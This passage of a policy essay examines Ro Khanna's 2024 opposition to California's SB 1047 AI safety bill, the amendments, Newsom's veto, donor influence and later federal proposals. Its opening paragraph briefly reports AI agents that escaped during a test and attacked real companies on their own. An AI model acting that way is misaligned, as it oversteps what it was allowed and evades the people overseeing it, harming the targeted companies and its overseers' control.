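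Wiener went further and said of the people who had called his side's fears science fiction: "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." The incident counts against anyone who thought that AI systems would not attack real companies on their own any time soon. It counts less against Khanna, who wrote in 2024 of "very real risks" and objected mainly to the bill's likely effects on small firms and innovation. It also gives some support to Lofgren's warning that the science of testing was immature, since the agents escaped during a test.

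Khanna and Lofgren told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, while most of the letter's other signers declined to comment or did not answer. Khanna said, "The better way to regulate it is at the federal level." He blamed the incident on reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding the results they achieve, and wanted an AI Safety Institute with power over the method.

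At the end of September, Khanna announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban AI that improves itself until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). He said that the risk of extinction had to be taken seriously (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026). Two years earlier, he had signed a letter that faulted SB 1047 for dwelling on "hypothetical existential risks". He had not dropped his older concerns, and in December he was urging Congress to regulate and tax AI to protect jobs (IANS, *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*, 2026).

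### Whether Khanna's positions on state laws are consistent

Khanna's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 is consistent with his defence of the states' right to regulate in 2025. A legislator can think that California should be free to pass AI laws and that SB 1047 was a bad one. In his statement on the bill, Khanna criticised its likely effects but did not question California's authority. SB 53 was also easier for him to support because it required less of developers.

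Khanna's reasons are harder to reconcile. In December 2025 he defended state AI laws, arguing that Congress was unlikely to act. Wiener and Gandhi had said the same about Congress in August 2024, when Khanna signed a letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, the most ambitious state AI bill. In September 2026 he defended signing the letter by saying federal regulation was better. If the hope of a better federal law was reason enough to reject SB 1047, it was also a reason to reject SB 53, which he had praised.

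Khanna could avoid the difficulty by returning to his original objection, that SB 1047 would have done too much damage to small firms and innovation whatever Congress did. But he would then have to explain why a federal agency modelled on nuclear regulation, with mandatory outside verification, would do less damage to them.

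## What Khanna's opposition changed before the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill 47 days after Khanna's statement. In that time, Khanna might have influenced the bill's wording, the votes on it, other opponents' campaign, or Newsom.

### The amendments

The committee passed the amendments two days after Khanna's statement, and some of them addressed his complaints. But the requests for them predated his statement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had written to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, on 23 July to offer its support if Wiener amended the bill (Anthropic, 2024). When Wiener announced the changes, he said they met the core concerns of Anthropic and "many others in the industry", according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Calvin attributed them to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. No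 known account credits Khanna with any of them.

The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the removal of the perjury clause were the amendments that came closest to addressing Khanna's charge about entrepreneurs and small businesses. Government Technology linked both to Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator. Wiener added the threshold in response to concerns from Tan's side, and Tan had used the perjury clause to argue that the bill could send developers to jail. Khanna had not named a provision, so Wiener would have had to guess what would satisfy him.

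Wiener also said in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom in a year when the state faced a large budget deficit. If he was trying to make the bill easier to sign, Lofgren's letter of 7 August may have added to the pressure on him. Khanna's statement probably came too late to add much.

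The amendments did not win Khanna over either. In a second letter to Newsom, on 21 August, Anthropic said the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic had asked for, and that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Khanna had objected to the bill "as currently written", so he could have reconsidered once it changed. Gandhi asked everyone who signed the delegation letter to retract their opposition. There is no sign that Khanna did, and the Los Angeles Times still listed him as an opponent when the bill passed.

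### The votes in the legislature

Both houses passed the amended bill, by 48–16 and 30–9. Among members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo tried hardest to change those votes. They wrote a letter to the Speaker, which Khanna did not sign. Before a key vote, Lofgren also personally urged other legislators to reject the bill, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Khanna did sign the delegation letter, but it would matter only if the legislature passed the bill.

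The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill fell six votes short of that threshold in the Assembly. A few legislators swayed by members of Congress could in theory have determined whether an override was possible, but the legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979.

### How other opponents used Khanna's name

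Khanna's effect is easiest to see among the bill's other opponents. Three days after his statement, Pelosi issued a press release saying that "prominent California leaders have spoken out" and naming Eshoo and Khanna, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*. She linked to the delegation letter rather than Khanna's own statement. She also cited Lofgren's letter to Wiener and referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill.

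When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto on 22 August, it cited Khanna's press release and said it shared many of the concerns that Lofgren and Khanna had raised about the bill's "vast scope". Khanna and the Chamber had both warned about small businesses, but Khanna had not complained about scope, so the Chamber was using his name to support its own argument on that point.

Other groups besides CCIA relied on the delegation letter. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) quoted the delegation's claim that developers could not reasonably be expected to control everything users do with their products. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) mentioned growing opposition in California's congressional delegation. KQED named Khanna, Lofgren and Pelosi as Silicon Valley members of Congress who had spoken out to kill the bill.

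These groups had their own reasons to oppose SB 1047 and would probably have done so without Khanna. Democrats in Congress added opposition from within Newsom's own party, which the groups could not supply themselves. A Democrat had written the bill, a Democratic legislature had passed it, and the public seemed to like it. Californians favoured it by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording opponents and supporters had agreed on, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. If only Meta, Google and their investors had objected, a veto would have looked like a favour to them. Because a former Speaker and eight House Democrats also opposed the bill, Newsom could treat it as an issue that divided his party.

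It also helped that members of Congress rarely comment on state legislation, which the signers themselves called "somewhat unusual." Khanna may have been particularly useful because he often argued that people outside the big technology companies should have a say over AI. This is an inference, since nobody in Newsom's office is known to have said that Khanna's name mattered.

### The veto message and Khanna's statement

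If Khanna had persuaded Newsom, some of Khanna's reasoning might appear in Newsom's (2024) veto message to the state Senate.

| Khanna on 13 August | Newsom on 29 September | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs legislation | California must adopt safety protocols before a catastrophe | Yes |
| The bill would be ineffective | It could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models may prove as dangerous as large ones | On the conclusion; Khanna gave no reason |
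| It would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses | It looks only at the largest and most expensive models | No |
| It would hurt innovation in California | It might curtail innovation, and California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies | Yes |
| Lawmakers should start with labelling, then privacy and antitrust | He had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in 30 days | Partly; Newsom did not mention antitrust |

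They agree most clearly on innovation, but nearly every opponent of the bill made that argument, so it says little about who persuaded Newsom.

Khanna's and Newsom's objections conflict over small firms. A new bill that answered Newsom's objection by covering small, specialised models would have put duties on some of the firms Khanna wanted to protect. Astral Codex Ten, whose account draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, doubted that anybody really held Newsom's view. This doubt goes a little too far, since Lofgren and Eshoo had also objected to rules that applied to only a few major firms.

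The blog also suggested, more charitably, that Newsom wanted to regulate the uses of AI and not the models. This fits his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments" or for critical decisions. It is also close to the position of the industry coalition, which objected in the letter NetChoice published that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Khanna's statement does not include this argument.

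Newsom's demand for "empirical evidence and science" is closer to the delegation letter, whose signers had called the methods for understanding AI risk immature. Lofgren welcomed the veto and likewise said that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data. Wiener replied in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that it was "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in evidence. He added that he would have welcomed these criticisms from Newsom's office while there was still time to change the bill.

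Newsom sided with Wiener on the role of the states. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He named no member of Congress in the veto message and mentioned Congress only as a body that might fail to legislate. He also took catastrophic risks more seriously than the delegation had in its letter. According to the California Governor's Office (2024), on the day of the veto he signed SB 896, which directed the state's Office of Emergency Services to expand its work on AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties.

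### Newsom's remarks in September and the industry's lobbying

Newsom had discussed the bill publicly on 17 September at a San Francisco conference held by the software company Salesforce. Fortune reported that he was worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". That argument had come from Lofgren rather than Khanna. In Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), he said of California's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He was also weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

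The delegation letter had drawn the same contrast, and Newsom's reported remarks come closest to the letter here. But many people in the debate talked about hypothetical risks, and much of the letter's passage came from Lofgren. Even if the letter did influence Newsom on this point, Khanna would deserve only a small share of the credit.

Newsom also said that the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He may have been joking, but if last-minute persuasion mattered, it favoured people who could reach him in September. No public account mentions a call from Khanna.

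The industry had more ways to reach Newsom. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies in the first half of 2024. Ron Conway, an investor who fought the bill, had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Newsom also had to consider the state budget, because much of the rise and fall in California's income tax revenue depends on how well the technology industry is doing. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, rejected the idea that Newsom had to be the industry's friend or enemy and said he could both protect the public and encourage innovation.

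*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* described the opposition in Congress as a serious setback for Wiener. The article traced that opposition from Lofgren to Pelosi, who is close to Newsom, and did not mention Khanna. It also called the veto one of Newsom's least surprising decisions of the year.

Newsom would therefore probably have vetoed the bill even if Khanna had stayed silent. Lofgren would still have organised the letter, Pelosi would still have had influence with Newsom, and the companies would still have lobbied. It is harder to say whether he would have vetoed it without any opposition from Democrats in Congress, of whom Khanna was one, but not the most important.

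Newsom has since changed his mind about parts of the bill. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that in September 2026 he told state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch".

### Donations and the charge of industry influence

The day after the delegation letter appeared, the journalist Garrison Lovely, who covered the bill for The Nation, wrote that it was full of industry talking points "repackaged under congressional letterhead" and that many of its signers had taken a lot of money from the technology industry. Khanna's signature disappointed Lovely most, because he had thought well of Khanna. Gandhi also thought the letter echoed industry talking points, but left open whether this was intentional. Transformer pointed more directly to a motive, calling Google "a major donor" to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna.

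Khanna's campaign records support only part of this. Companies cannot legally give to candidates for Congress, so "Google" means people who work there. They gave Khanna $161,030 in the 2024 election cycle, more than the staff of any other company, according to Legilist. That was about 1.5 percent of the $10.57 million that Legilist's *Campaign Finance* lists as his total. Only $2,000 came from political action committees, the usual route for corporate money.

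Investors gave much more. According to an earlier Vote Smart snapshot of the same cycle, people in securities and investment had supplied $1.29 million of the $7.46 million Khanna had raised, or about 17 percent. That category covers much of finance, including venture capital, and the venture firms Accel and Kleiner Perkins appear among his top ten sources, at $33,000 each. Some venture capitalists were among the bill's fiercest opponents, so these contributions are better evidence for Lovely's point than the Google money.

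The donations are still weak evidence of motive. A congressman from Silicon Valley will get donations from people in technology whatever he does, because many of his constituents work in it. Wiener's office also said that polls found tech workers more likely than the general public to support SB 1047, so donations from Google's staff did not necessarily push Khanna towards opposing it. In the same statement, Khanna asked for stronger antitrust law, which Google had little reason to want.

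In February 2024, the month Wiener introduced the bill, Khanna held a closed-door meeting on AI with 22 academics, whom he presented as more objective than technology executives. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found in *Working the Refs* that 15 of them had ties to big technology companies and that Khanna had not disclosed this. Those 15 included Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, who both became prominent critics of SB 1047, though there is no evidence that they discussed the bill with Khanna. Some of the other academics had criticized the industry. Khanna's office did not respond to the group's questions, and he is not known to have answered Lovely.

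By 2026, some industry money was going to Khanna's opponents. Conway gave $14,000 to Ethan Agarwal's campaign against Khanna, while 22 AI and cryptocurrency companies and people associated with them gave Khanna $188,467, according to Citation Needed.

### The request to Congress after the veto

Although they opposed SB 1047, the delegation letter's signers supported CalCompute and said that whistleblower protections were needed. After the veto, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged the signers and Pelosi to pass such protections in Congress. In the group's letter, part of which MacKenzie published, he argued that restrictive non-disclosure agreements were stopping AI companies' staff from telling federal officials about risks.

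Two years later, Congress had still not done it. In December 2025, the National Whistleblower Center (2025) warned Congress that overriding state AI laws would "strip away critical protections for whistleblowers". After Wiener's election in November 2026, the measures he wanted from Congress included whistleblower protections, testing, audits and a kill switch, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He also wanted a strong federal AI regulator and cited legislation proposed by Khanna as an example.
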